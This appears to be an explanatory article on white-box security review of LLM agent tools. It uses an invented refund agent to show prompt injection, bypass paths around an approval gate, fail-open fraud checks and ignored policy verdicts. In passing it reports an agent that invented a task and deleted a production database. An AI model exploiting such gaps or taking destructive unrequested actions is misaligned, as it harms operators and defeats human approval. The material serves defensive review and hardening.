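# White-box security review of LLM agent tools: bypass paths, hostile inputs and memory checks before high-risk actions

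## What the reviewer reads and who the attacker is

An LLM agent is a program that hands some of its decisions to a large language model (LLM) and acts on the model's replies. It acts through tools, which are functions in the program that the model can request, such as running a command, reading a file or moving money. A white-box security review reads the source code of those functions and the code around them. The reviewer checks whether any route through the program reaches a dangerous operation without its security check, and whether the tools withstand hostile arguments. The reviewer also checks whether a failure can cause an action to be allowed, and whether the agent relies on stored memory without verifying it.

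The review mainly examines the program, and the model only indirectly. *Agent Audit* (2026), which presents a scanner for agents written in Python, traces many security failures to the surrounding software: tool functions that pass untrusted input to dangerous operations, credentials exposed in deployment files, and excessive privileges in configurations of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model's replies reveal little about whether the agent is secure. A harmless reply can lead to an insecure operation, depending on what the program does with it, and a guardrail may block a harmful reply before it takes effect.

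Lv and colleagues assume an auditor who works for the agent's owner, typically as a maintainer or in-house security engineer, and reviews the agent before release. The auditor can read the source code, configuration files, prompts, tool definitions, bindings to outside services, permission settings and guardrails. This is a sensible list, because someone who sees the tool functions without the permission settings cannot tell which calls would go through.

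### One tool call, from prompt to memory

One invented example, an agent that handles refund tickets for an online shop, shows the whole route. The agent can read a customer's ticket, attach a receipt to the reply email, save a note about the customer for later conversations, and issue a refund. The shop requires a person to approve any refund above $100 and an outside risk service to score each refund for fraud. A nightly job retries failed refunds.

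```
tool read_ticket(id):            return tickets[id].text
tool attach_receipt(path):       return email.attach(open("receipts/" + path))
tool save_note(customer, text):  notes[customer].add(text)
tool issue_refund(customer, account, amount):
    return payments.send(customer, account, amount)

function risk(args):
    try:       return risk_service.score(args)      # 0 = harmless, 1 = fraud
    on error:  return 0

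function gate(call):                                # permission gate
    if call.tool != "issue_refund":            return ALLOW
    score = risk(call.args)
    if call.args.amount > 100 or score > 0.8:  return ask_person(call)
    return ALLOW

function dispatch(call):                            # dispatcher
    try:
        if gate(call) != ALLOW:  return "refused"
        return run(call.tool, call.args)
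    on error:
        if call.tool == "issue_refund":  failed_refunds.add(call.args)
        return "failed"

function handle(ticket_id, customer):               # one conversation
    messages = [POLICY, notes[customer], "Resolve ticket " + ticket_id]
    repeat:
        reply = model(messages)
        call = parse(reply)
        if call is none:  return reply
        messages.add(reply, dispatch(call))

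function nightly_job():
    for args in failed_refunds.take_all():  issue_refund(args)
```

The listing does not show that `model` sends the descriptions of the four tools along with the messages. It also omits that `ask_person` displays the call to a staff member, returns their ALLOW or REFUSE, and raises an error if nobody answers within an hour.

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. `handle` first builds the prompt from the shop's standing instructions (`POLICY`), any notes from earlier conversations with this customer, and the task. The model's first reply requests `read_ticket`, and the ticket's text joins the messages. Its second reply contains another tool call, a structured request that names `issue_refund` and supplies a customer, an account and the amount 40. `parse` extracts that request from the reply. The dispatcher, the code that receives a tool call and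 runs the matching function, first passes the request to the permission gate. The gate decides whether a call may run, must stop, or needs a person's approval. The amount is under $100 and the risk score is low, so the gate returns ALLOW. The dispatcher runs `issue_refund` and moves the money only after that.

The result goes back into `messages`, where the model reads it on the next turn. If the model then requests `save_note`, the agent saves part of this conversation to persistent memory. A conversation with the same customer next month will start with that note in the prompt.

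The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a structured request, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the same exchange into five steps, with the application executing the call. A reviewer usually cannot read the code of tools that run on the provider's servers.

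*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own machine. It names the parts that data passes through between input and action: the prompt builder, parser, tool dispatcher, permission gate, memory writer, network client and loader for add-on skills. Each part runs with the agent's full privileges, so nothing inside the program stops a fault in one part from affecting the others. The refund agent is built the same way. All its functions share one process and one set of credentials, so the payment provider treats every function as authorized to send money.

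Often no person sees the model's output before it takes effect. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 917 language model outputs through the code of 40 popular open-source agents. They found that 48% reached control flow or execution, where an output could determine what the program did next or run as code. Of those, 73% never reached a person, as would be the case for the $40 refund.

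### Sources, sinks and high-risk actions

Reviewers describe such a program with two terms from older work on software security. A source is a place where data that an attacker may control enters the program. A sink is an operation that does harm if it receives the wrong data.

The most obvious source of untrusted input in the refund agent is the ticket text, which any customer can write. The saved notes are a less obvious source, because a note may repeat what a ticket claimed. Once the model has read either, the arguments of its next tool call may contain an outsider's words, so a careful reviewer also treats the parsed call as untrusted, even though it comes from the shop's own model.

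`payments.send` is the obvious sink. `open` and `email.attach` together form another, since they read a file and put it into an email that leaves the company. Zhang and colleagues also count the memory writer as a sink, even though writing a note looks much milder. They group it with command execution, file operations and network requests because text that enters memory can reach the model in a later turn as if it were a trusted instruction.

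A high-risk action is one that is hard to undo or harmful if wrong, such as a payment, a deletion or a change of permissions. `issue_refund` is high-risk because money sent to an outside account may never come back. Emailing a file probably is too, because nobody can unsend the wrong one. Reading a ticket is not high-risk. Saving a note is borderline because staff can delete a bad note, but perhaps not before the agent has relied on it for a refund.

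To find the code worth inspecting, Zhang and colleagues look at the boundaries where the agent takes in something it does not control and turns it into something privileged. There are three: where user input enters the core, where the core hands work to a tool, and where the agent reaches outside resources. At each they ask what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands in between. The refund agent gives these answers:

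| Boundary | Data an attacker may control | Operation that follows | Code in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text enters the prompt | ticket text, saved notes | the model chooses a tool and its arguments | `handle` |
| A call reaches a tool | tool name, path, note text, account, amount | the program opens a file, stores a note or starts a payment | `parse`, `gate`, `dispatch` |
| Something leaves the shop | account, amount, attached file | money or a document goes to an outsider | the tool functions themselves |

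The last column is in effect the reviewer's reading list. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls the corresponding risks Tool Misuse (ASI02), Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05), and Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06). Memory & Context Poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's memory.

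### White-box, grey-box and black-box

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies tests by how much the tester knows about a system's internal structure and implementation. *White box testing* assumes explicit and substantial knowledge, *focused testing* (also called grey-box testing) assumes some, and *black box testing* assumes none.

A black-box tester of the refund agent would file tickets and watch which refunds arrive. A grey-box tester might also have the tool descriptions or the logs, or might use grey-box fuzzing, which generates many inputs and uses partial feedback from the running program to choose the next ones. The white-box reviewer has the listing above. This makes a considerable difference even for a program this small, because someone who only files tickets has no particular reason to suspect that `nightly_job` exists.

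Readers who come from machine learning will know "white-box" in another sense. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses "white-box access" to mean access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations and gradients, together with the ability to train it further. The paper classes access to source code, documentation and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning uses "white-box" in a third sense, to describe an attacker who has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture.

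"White-box" here means that the reviewer can read the agent's source code, but may not have access to the model's internals. The shop in the example probably rents its model from a provider and has no access to the weights, but a review of its refund code can still be fully white-box. Casper and colleagues criticize black-box audits partly because an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study a system's filters separately from the rest of it. The same problem applies here. If a fraudulent ticket produces no refund, an outside tester can't tell whether the gate blocked it or the model declined to issue it.

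### The attacker, and the case without one

Weng and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence some of the content that reaches the model, such as a file, a web page or the output of a tool, but cannot alter the agent's code or configuration. The attacker typically uses indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in that content to steer the model. For the refund agent, the attacker could be a customer, or a stranger whose email a customer pasted into a ticket. This person can write anything in the ticket but cannot edit `gate`, raise the $100 limit or log in as staff.

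This limits what the attacker can change, but not what the attacker knows. All 40 agents in the study by Weng and colleagues are open source, so an attacker can read the same code as the reviewer. It seems wise to assume the attacker can read private code too, since a check that works only while it is secret is weak.

Lv and colleagues use a slightly broader scope, which includes actions that arise from direct conversation with the agent. They note that in a deployment with many users, a malicious user may affect the others through shared resources. Attacks that use a stolen staff password or tampered code from a supplier need a different review.

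Sometimes there is no attacker, and the harm starts with a model error such as misreading an amount, confusing two customers or inventing an identifier. Weng and colleagues looked for gaps in the checks around model calls that could lead to real harm, and grouped them by root cause into 60 mechanisms. Of these, 38 needed an attacker, 5 needed only a model error, and 17 could start either way, so more than a third (22 of 60) could cause harm without an attacker. In JARVIS, one of the agents they tested, the model had to pick a tool from an empty pool of candidates. In all five runs, it made up identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue, and the program accepted them.

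*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-lead of OWASP's list for agents, describes a more damaging case from the coding platform Replit, where an agent invented a maintenance task for itself and ran a command that deleted a production database. The deck lists the incident under rogue agents, but a reviewer of tool code would ask what stood between the model's request and the delete command. Such incidents make "nobody would bother to attack us" a poor reply to a finding, because the same check is missing whether the bad value comes from an attacker or a mistake.

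### Why a refusal does not replace a check

Current models refuse many malicious requests, but tests by Weng and colleagues suggest that these refusals give limited protection. They tried to trigger their 60 mechanisms with up to ten differently worded attempts for each, using a real model wherever the bad value had to come from one. Of the 60, 38 triggered and 22 did not. In 15 of those 22, the model or its hosting service's safety filter declined to produce the dangerous value. In three non-adversarial cases the model made no mistake, and four tests could not run to completion. They attribute none of the 22 to a working check in the agent's own code.

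OpenManus, for example, has a tool that runs Python code written by the model. The model recognized the injection in all ten attempts, which is a good result for the model but doesn't change the tool. In another agent, khoj, the dispatcher skips an authorization check. All ten attempts there failed because the model refused four times, ignored the instruction four times and got the format wrong by mistake twice. These tests used a single model, deepseek-v4-flash. An owner can replace it without changing the tools, and the new model may not refuse.

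A refusal also works only if the code that processes the reply handles it correctly. Zhang and colleagues observe that a refusal does no good if the parser strips it out. Weng and colleagues found another failure in Codewhale, a coding agent that runs part of a reply as Python when the reply contains a certain marker. The model declined a malicious request but mentioned the marker while explaining why, and the program ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

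OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* warns that controls are not enforced against injection if they exist only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. It recommends testing the validation of tool calls without the model, by sending crafted calls straight to the access-control layer. For the refund agent, that means sending `dispatch` a request for $5,000 and checking whether a member of staff gets a message.

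The same guide calls for reporting model-dependent results as rates, because a model may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. A sentence in `POLICY` that forbids large refunds without approval makes such refunds rarer, but nobody knows in advance by how much. The comparison `amount > 100` gives the same result for a given amount on every call that passes through `gate`.

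## Deciding which checks a tool needs before reading its code

The refund tool in the example is a single line that passes a customer, an account and an amount to `payments.send`. The tool never checks that the customer bought anything, and its arguments don't include an order number. A reviewer can easily miss the absent check because nothing in the line itself looks wrong.

Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they wrote automated rules for finding defects. The rules worked best on defects with a recognizable pattern, such as a file operation with no path check near it. They did worse on incomplete denylists, which are lists of forbidden values with a necessary entry missing. An incomplete denylist looks like correct code to anyone who doesn't know what belongs on the list. A function that changes a customer's record without checking whose record it is also looks correct to anyone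 who doesn't know the check is required. To find either defect, the reviewer needs a source other than the code that states what the code should do.

Reading the code first makes that statement harder to write, because a reviewer can easily mistake what the code does for what it should do. The clearest evidence comes from language models that write software tests. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had a model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The model revised each test for up to six rounds until it passed on the code it had been given, which explains part of this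 result, but existing test generators also work this way.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found a similar effect when a model only had to judge tests. The model was worse at recognizing a correct test when the code shown with it had a bug. In one explanation, it took the expected value from the implementation.

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried the opposite order. Five models worked out the expected behavior for 10 real bugs from a plain-language requirement, without seeing source code, and their answers followed the requirement more closely than the program under test. The evidence is weak because the study is small and the researchers wrote each requirement by looking at how developers had fixed the bug, while a reviewer has no fix to look at. None of these experiments tested human security reviewers either, although people probably feel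 the same temptation.

The remedy is to write the expected contract, a list of the conditions the code must enforce, before reading the source. The reviewer derives these conditions from the code's task, then checks the source against them.

### Three stages and three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues built their study of call sites, the places where a program calls a model, around this order. The refund agent has one call site, the line `reply = model(messages)`. A contract for a call site has three parts. Pre-conditions cover what the model receives and what it may do, such as which tools it can request. Prompt constraints cover how the program words its request. Post-conditions cover which replies the program accepts.

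These names can confuse a tool reviewer. The comparison `amount > 100` happens before the refund, but it is a post-condition because it applies to a reply the model has already given.

Each condition also needs an assurance level, which describes how firmly the program enforces it:

- **Prompt-only:** the condition appears in the prompt, and no code verifies that the model complied.
- **Code-checked:** the program tests the condition and can stop the action.
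- **Capability-bound:** the agent lacks the means to violate the condition.

Suppose the shop wants refunds to go back to the card that paid for the order. It could write this rule in `POLICY`, or check in `gate` that the refund account matches the one that paid. It could also give the agent a payment credential that can only reverse an earlier charge, if the payment provider offers one. With that credential, neither a bad reply from the model nor a bug in `gate` could send the money to a stranger.

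Developers often leave a condition in the prompt when code could easily enforce it. TradingAgents, one of the systems that Weng and colleagues studied, has a prompt that limits the model to eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Weng and colleagues counted 268 such conditions on the form of a reply across 27 systems.

The level makes a large practical difference. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent through simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. With the rules only in the prompt, 66.3% of the airline agent's state-changing calls broke a rule. When code checked every call against the rules, this fell to 2.6%, and the retail figure fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline result depends partly on how strictly one reads a rule about customer confirmation, but even on the looser reading, violations fell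 about fourteenfold.

### Five questions that produce candidate checks

To decide what to check, Zhang and colleagues started with STRIDE, an established list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They left out denial of service, which usually shows up only in a running program, and repudiation (denying having done something), which concerns audit logs. They split tampering in two because hostile text that enters a prompt passes through different code from hostile data that changes what a tool does.

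This gave them five trust boundaries, each with a yes-or-no question. They overlap with the three crossing points in the earlier table, but here they classify the program by the kind of check it needs.

| Boundary | Question for the reviewer | Applied to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Text enters the prompt | Is the text safe to put among trusted instructions? | Can a saved note pass for shop policy? |
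| A value reaches code that acts on it | Is the value safe to execute or act on? | Are the account and amount in the call acceptable? |
| An action touches a resource | Does the action stay within its permitted files, sandbox and size? | Does `attach_receipt` stay inside the receipts folder? |
| Data leaves the program | Is the address, log line or error message safe to send? | Can an error message show a customer someone else's account? |
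| A caller reaches a function | May this caller use this function? | Does this customer own the order? |

The questions are useful prompts, but they won't produce a complete contract. None of them would lead a reviewer to check whether the shop has already paid a refund, or whether the refund exceeds the price of the goods. These conditions depend on the business, so the reviewer has to get them from the shop's policy or staff. A shop that may later need to prove who approved a payment should also put repudiation back on the list.

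### The contract for `issue_refund`

The tool's task is to repay customers for orders that went wrong, under the shop's rules. A contract for it might look like this:

| Stage | Condition | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-condition | The customer's identity comes from the login, and the model cannot change it. | capability-bound |
| Pre-condition | The agent can send money only to the payment method that paid for the order. | capability-bound |
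| Prompt constraint | The model approves only complaints that the refund policy covers. | prompt-only |
| Post-condition | The order belongs to the customer. | code-checked |
| Post-condition | All refunds on the order together do not exceed what the customer paid. | code-checked |
| Post-condition | A member of staff has approved this exact refund if it takes the order's total refunds above $100. | code-checked |
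| Post-condition | The risk service has returned a score, and a member of staff has approved the refund if the score is high. | code-checked |
| Post-condition | The shop pays the refund at most once, even if the program retries. | code-checked |

Several of these lines can come from published rules for similar agents. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a system that checks tool calls in code. Its rules for a retail agent require that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the customer has confirmed the exact action. The system can also stop an action from running twice when the agent retries after an unclear response. It does not accept the text in a tool's output as evidence for any of these checks. For the refund agent, the program must therefore look up the order in the shop's own records, even if a ticket contains the words "order 512 is mine".

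The line about payment methods is based on an example in *LedgerAgent* (2026). A customer who had paid with a gift card wanted the refund on a Mastercard. The agent's code blocked the call and returned the reason. The model explained the rule, the customer accepted a refund to the gift card, and the second call went through. No attacker was involved, and the example shows that a failed check doesn't have to end the conversation.

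One line stays at prompt-only because no simple comparison can decide whether a complaint about a dented kettle qualifies for a refund. That takes judgement, which is presumably why the shop uses a model. The other lines limit the damage a wrong judgement can do.

The contract gives no number for a high fraud score. The listing uses 0.8, but if a reviewer copies that number into the contract, the code will match it even if 0.8 is the wrong threshold. The number should come from whoever handles fraud at the shop.

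Weng and colleagues add a condition to a contract only if it passes three tests. It must be necessary, which the analyst shows with a concrete failure that could happen without it. It must not reject legitimate uses, and it must not follow from the other conditions. For example, a credential that can only reverse an earlier charge would probably also cap the amount, so the contract could omit the separate condition on the total.

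The second test matters more than it can seem to. Yu and colleagues used a model to turn written policies into rules that code could enforce. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user first. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that performed the login. Structural defects like this affected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer.

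Other faulty rules looked sensible until Yu and colleagues replayed them over recorded conversations. In an earlier test domain, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. The shop could similarly run the draft contract over last month's genuine refunds to see which ones it would have stopped.

### Comparing the contract with the code

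Only now does the reviewer open the source. Weng and colleagues give each expected condition one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The code enforces the condition at the right stage and level, on every path. | The prompt covers which complaints qualify, assuming that `POLICY` lists them. |
| Partial | The code covers only some values, conditions or paths. | `gate` compares each refund with $100 but ignores earlier refunds on the same order. |
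| Misplaced | The code enforces the condition at a later stage or a weaker level. | None, but this would apply if `POLICY` named the original card and no code enforced it. |
| Missing | Nothing in the code corresponds to the condition. | No code checks who owns the order, caps the total or prevents a second payment. |
| Conflicting | The code permits what the condition forbids. | The model fills in both the customer and the account. |

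The line about fraud scores also conflicts with the code, because `risk` returns 0 when the service fails. `nightly_job` never calls `gate`, which is a second weakness in the approval check.

The gap rate is the share of expected conditions that the code does not satisfy:

$$\text{gap rate} = \frac{\text{number of expected conditions with any verdict except "satisfied"}}{\text{number of expected conditions}}$$

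The refund agent satisfies one of eight conditions, so its gap rate is 7/8, or about 88%. That is slightly worse than the 85% of the worst real system in the study, but the refund agent is an invented example with planted defects.

The 40 agents in the study contained 496 call sites in about 13.4 million lines of code across four languages. Weng and colleagues divided the sites into 579 tasks because one call site can do several jobs. They used three LLM agents that worked separately. The first read only a description of the task and derived the expected contract. The second read only the code and extracted the conditions it enforced. The third compared the two lists. Human reviewers then checked the results, and those who judged the expected contracts could not see the source code.

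Of the 2,699 expected conditions, 63% had a gap. Partial coverage was the most common gap, at 39% of all conditions, while 15% were missing, 5% conflicting and 4% misplaced. Developers more often wrote a check that covered too little than forgot to write one.

Counting checks would overstate how many call sites meet their contracts. At 82% of call sites, code checked something both before and after the model call, but only 5.3% of sites (26 of the 492 with conditions to judge) satisfied their whole contract. The median site satisfied a third of it. Weng and colleagues call this gap the central result of the study.

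The 5.3% is less alarming than it looks, because a site fails this test if it misses even one condition. The median task had four conditions. If the code had a 37% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all four only about 2% of the time. The 5.3% therefore adds little information beyond the 63%. Many of the gaps are also harmless, since the missing condition lay on a route to real harm in only 7% of them.

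Post-conditions had the highest gap rate, at 72%, even though code rather than the prompt enforced 97% of the post-conditions that developers had written. Much of that code cleans up replies or recovers from errors. Weng and colleagues found 557 cases of code extracting and tidying the usable part of a reply, but only 114 checks that a value was in an allowed list or range. For example, a program may confirm that a refund request parses but never compare the amount with the price of the order.

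Developers protected the important call sites only slightly better than the others. The gap rate was 61% where the model's output decided what the program did next or ran as code, and 66% elsewhere. Only 25% of the conditions that needed a capability boundary had one.

### A check for the wrong thing

Codewhale, the coding agent that ran parts of its model's refusal as Python, is an example of a partial verdict. Version 0.8.62 includes a function called `has_repl_block`, which, as its name suggests, tests whether a reply contains a block of code to run. Someone who searches the source for a check before the Python runs will find this function and may well stop looking.

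A contract would instead require that code run only if the model has requested it. In the version that Weng and colleagues examined, the check passes whenever the marker for a code block appears in the reply, so it can't distinguish a request to run code from a sentence that mentions the marker. They expected two conditions at this point and judged both partial. Of the nine attacks that failed, six did so because the reply lacked the closing marker that the parser needs, rather than because of this check. One fix would be to accept code only as an argument of a structured tool call, which a refusal would not contain.

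Codewhale had a related defect in another tool, which types into a command session that is already open. According to *CVE-2026-75857 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, Codewhale's tools that run code require approval by default, but this one overrode the default with a setting that approved its calls automatically. The approval check existed here too, and a reviewer had to compare its value with the contract to see the problem.

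### Whether the contract is just the reviewer's opinion

A developer who receives a list of gaps may object, with some justification, that the reviewer invented the standard. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an expected contract is a reconstruction of what the code should do, and that other analysts might include slightly different conditions.

Their main answer is that people who judged the contracts separately mostly agreed. Two reviewers labeled each expected condition without seeing the other's labels, and a third settled the disagreements. The study reports agreement of 0.95 on a measure called Gwet's AC1, but only 0.60 on the more familiar Cohen's kappa. Both have the same form:

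$$\frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa and AC1 estimate $p_e$ differently, which matters when nearly every label is the same. Suppose each label was yes or no and both reviewers said no equally often. The published figures then imply that they agreed on about 96% of the conditions and that each rejected about 6%. Chance agreement is about 89% under kappa, which leaves little room for agreement above chance, and about 11% under AC1.

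Weng and colleagues prefer AC1 for this reason, which is a fair choice, but kappa better reflects the reviewers' disagreement over which conditions to reject. On the same assumptions, when one reviewer rejected a condition, the other rejected it only about 62% of the time. They agreed much less on doubtful conditions than on obvious ones. They agreed better on the verdicts, where kappa and AC1 were both 0.96.

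These figures also address only part of the objection. The reviewers were three of the study's own authors, who had refined their guidelines together on six pilot systems. They judged a list that an LLM agent had already written, correcting and adding to it where needed. The study did not test whether people who accept the same list would also write similar ones from scratch.

The code may still have influenced the contracts, because the task descriptions were based on it. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as relying on the implementation, but excluding those tasks changed the gap rate by less than one percentage point. Also, 15% of the expected conditions had no counterpart in the code, which would be hard to explain if the contracts had simply copied it. This evidence is fairly convincing, although a description could still omit a duty because the code omits it, and the review would miss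 that gap.

So the 63% is best read as a rough figure that depends on how demanding the analysts were. Individual gaps are more reliable, because each comes with a concrete failure that the developer can dispute. For example, two reviewers might well disagree about one line in the refund contract. The shop requires approval for "any refund above $100", and the contract applies this to the total refunded on an order. A developer could reasonably reply that the rule covers single refunds. The reviewer can then point out that, under that reading, five refunds of $90 on a $450 order would reach the customer without anyone at the shop seeing them, and ask whether the shop would accept that.

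## Code paths that skip a check

The refund agent has a check that asks a person to approve a large refund, but it protects the shop only if every refund goes through it. A bypass path is a route through the program that reaches a sink without passing the check meant to guard it. Reviewers easily overlook bypass paths because the check may be correct, so reading it line by line reveals nothing to fix.

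Complete mediation, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), rules out bypass paths. It requires a program to check every access to a protected object. They added two warnings that also apply to agents: the program needs a reliable way to identify where each request came from, and developers should be skeptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check.

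### When a check guards a sink

A control-flow graph represents a program as steps joined by arrows, with an arrow from each step to every step that can come next. Step $d$ dominates step $n$ if every path from the start of the program to $n$ passes through $d$. An agent usually has several entry points, which are places where execution can begin, so the reviewer adds one artificial start with an arrow to each of them. Only the start dominates the start. For any other step, the dominators follow from the steps just before it:

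$$\mathrm{Dom}(n) = \{n\} \cup \bigcap_{p \in \mathrm{pred}(n)} \mathrm{Dom}(p)$$

Here $\mathrm{pred}(n)$ is the set of steps with an arrow to $n$. A step's dominators are the step itself and every step that dominates all of its predecessors.

A check can guard a sink only if it dominates the sink, meaning that every path from an entry point to the sink passes through the check. To test this by hand, a reviewer can remove the check from the control-flow graph and look for any remaining path from an entry point to the sink.

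Dominance shows only that the check ran. The program must also block the sink unless the check returns ALLOW. That verdict must apply to the exact action that runs, with the same tool, arguments and user, so a staff member's approval of a $40 refund must not permit a $400 one.

### The nightly retry job

To find every route to the money, the reviewer starts at `payments.send` and works backwards through its callers. Only `issue_refund` calls it. The dispatcher calls `issue_refund` through `run`, and `nightly_job` calls it directly:

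```
conversation -> handle -> dispatch -> gate -(ALLOW)-> run --+

+-> issue_refund -> payments.send
scheduler ----> nightly_job --------------------------------+
```

If the reviewer crosses out `gate`, the lower path still reaches the payment. The formula gives the same answer. Write $S$ for the start and use initials for `handle`, `dispatch`, `gate`, `run`, `nightly_job` ($J$) and `issue_refund` ($I$):

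$$\mathrm{Dom}(R) = \{S, H, D, G, R\}, \qquad \mathrm{Dom}(J) = \{S, J\}$$

$$\mathrm{Dom}(I) = \{I\} \cup \big(\mathrm{Dom}(R) \cap \mathrm{Dom}(J)\big) = \{S, I\}$$

The gate is not in the last set, so it doesn't guard the payment.

`dispatch` adds a refund to the retry queue when the gate raises an error, just as it does when the payment provider rejects the refund. `ask_person`, for example, raises an error when nobody answers, so a $5,000 refund requested after the staff have gone home goes into the queue without approval, and the job pays it that night. The developer may object that only `dispatch` adds refunds to the queue, and that it calls the gate first. That objection holds for a refund that the gate allowed and the payment provider then rejected, but not for one queued because the gate raised an error.

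A test that sends `dispatch` a $5,000 request and checks whether a staff member gets a message would pass, even though the money still goes out a few hours later.

The calculation also shows where to put the repair. Apart from the artificial start, `issue_refund` is the only step before the payment that dominates it, so it is the one existing function where a single check can cover both routes:

```
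tool issue_refund(customer, account, amount):
    call = fixed_copy("issue_refund", customer, account, amount)
    if gate(call) != ALLOW:  return "refused"
    return payments.send(call.args)

function dispatch(call):
    try:       return run(call.tool, call.args)
    on error:
        if call.tool == "issue_refund":  failed_refunds.add(call.args)
        return "failed"

function nightly_job():
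    for args in failed_refunds.take_all():
        try:       issue_refund(args)
        on error:  failed_refunds.add(args)
```

`fixed_copy` makes a copy that no other code can change. The gate call has moved out of `dispatch`, because staff would otherwise have to approve each large refund twice. The job now puts a refund back in the queue if nobody answers, so the customer doesn't lose it. The shop should probably also run the job during working hours.

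Adding a gate call to `nightly_job` would have closed this path too, but developers would have to remember to add one for every new caller of `issue_refund`. The repair still fails if other code calls `payments.send` directly. An automated check can reject any change that adds such a call. A stronger option is to run `issue_refund` as a separate service and give only that service the payment credential.

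This repair only moves the check. `gate` still treats a failed fraud check as harmless, and the shop can still pay the same refund twice.

### How common these gaps are

Weng and colleagues call a check that holds only on the main path a "path-dependent check". They counted 101 such gaps at 81 call sites, in 28 of their 40 systems. These make up only 6% of all the gaps they found, but 30 of the 101 (30%) were technically exploitable, compared with 17% of gaps overall.

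An exploitable gap may have nothing to do with the harmful value, so Weng and colleagues also asked whether enforcing the missing condition would have hindered the attack. It would have for 23 of the path-dependent gaps (23%), compared with 7% of all gaps, and no other pattern had a higher share in their figures. In all 23 cases, though, the fix would have limited the attack without preventing it. A reviewer who finds one bypass path should therefore keep looking for others.

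### Routes that miss the check

The retry job is a second entry point. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a more exposed one. According to *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026), a record in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, it automatically started a web server that let callers run commands without authenticating. The record rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. A reviewer who starts at the chat window and reads forward might never find such a server, which is a good reason to start at the sink and read backwards. People also forget entry points such as message queues, administrative scripts and code that resumes an interrupted conversation.

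A program can also skip a check within a single entry point. SWE-agent, another coding agent, limits the model to one action per reply. Weng and colleagues found that it enforces this limit only when the reply arrives as a function call, because the check is inside the parser for that format. Developers tend to add a parser when they support a new reply format, and the new parser may lack the check. Checking the extracted action after parsing would cover every format.

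Khoj's dispatcher skips an authorization check. To fix this, it should check the user's permissions before running a tool, and take the user's identity from the login rather than from the model's reply.

A fix can also leave a bypass path open. The research agent gpt-researcher had a cross-site scripting flaw that could let an attacker's script run in a reader's browser. The developers gave two display functions a sanitizer, which removes scripts from text before the browser displays it. A third display function, for the chat panel, still lacked the sanitizer when Weng and colleagues examined it. Asking the model directly to repeat a script mostly failed, but the same script inside an ordinary table ran in a real browser in all five runs.

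The developers could have avoided this by making all three functions call one shared function that includes the sanitizer. After any such repair, the reviewer should search for every use of the sink, not only the lines named in the bug report. Even experts who look for sibling paths can't always close them. Weng and colleagues wrote patches for 38 confirmed problems. All 38 stopped the original attack, but only 23 also closed every variant and sibling path.

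### Checks that run without deciding anything

A check can run on every path to a sink and still have no effect on it. The browser agent skyvern has a policy engine that judges its actions. In tests by Weng and colleagues, the engine denied a malicious click in every run, but the dispatch code never read the decision. The attack succeeded in four of five runs.

Developers sometimes run a new policy this way on purpose, to see what it would block before they enforce it. The policy code doesn't show whether they ever went on to enforce it, so the reviewer has to follow the returned verdict to where the program uses it. If `dispatch` called `gate(call)` on a line of its own and ignored the result, the gate would still dominate `run`, but its verdict would have no effect. This is why the drawing above labels the arrow ALLOW. The reviewer should check whether that arrow dominates the sink, not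 just whether the gate does.

A program may also follow a check's result but run the check too late. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks at startup whether the user trusts the project folder. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in versions before 1.0.111 that could run code from an untrusted project before the user accepted. In a separate flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, a malicious project could extract data, including the user's API keys, before the user answered, so a refusal would have come too late.

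Rashidi compares the first flaw to a race between a check and an action. The flaw is simpler to describe using the graph, where the sink comes before the check on the path, so the check cannot dominate the sink. Until the user answers the dialog, the program should not load anything from the project that can run code or contact a server. Both flaws occurred at the same point in startup, so a reviewer who finds one early action should list everything else that happens before the dialog.

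### Changes between approval and execution

Sometimes an action runs only after passing its check, but something changes in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Agents are especially exposed to it because a person's approval takes much longer than a comparison in code. `ask_person`, for example, can wait up to an hour.

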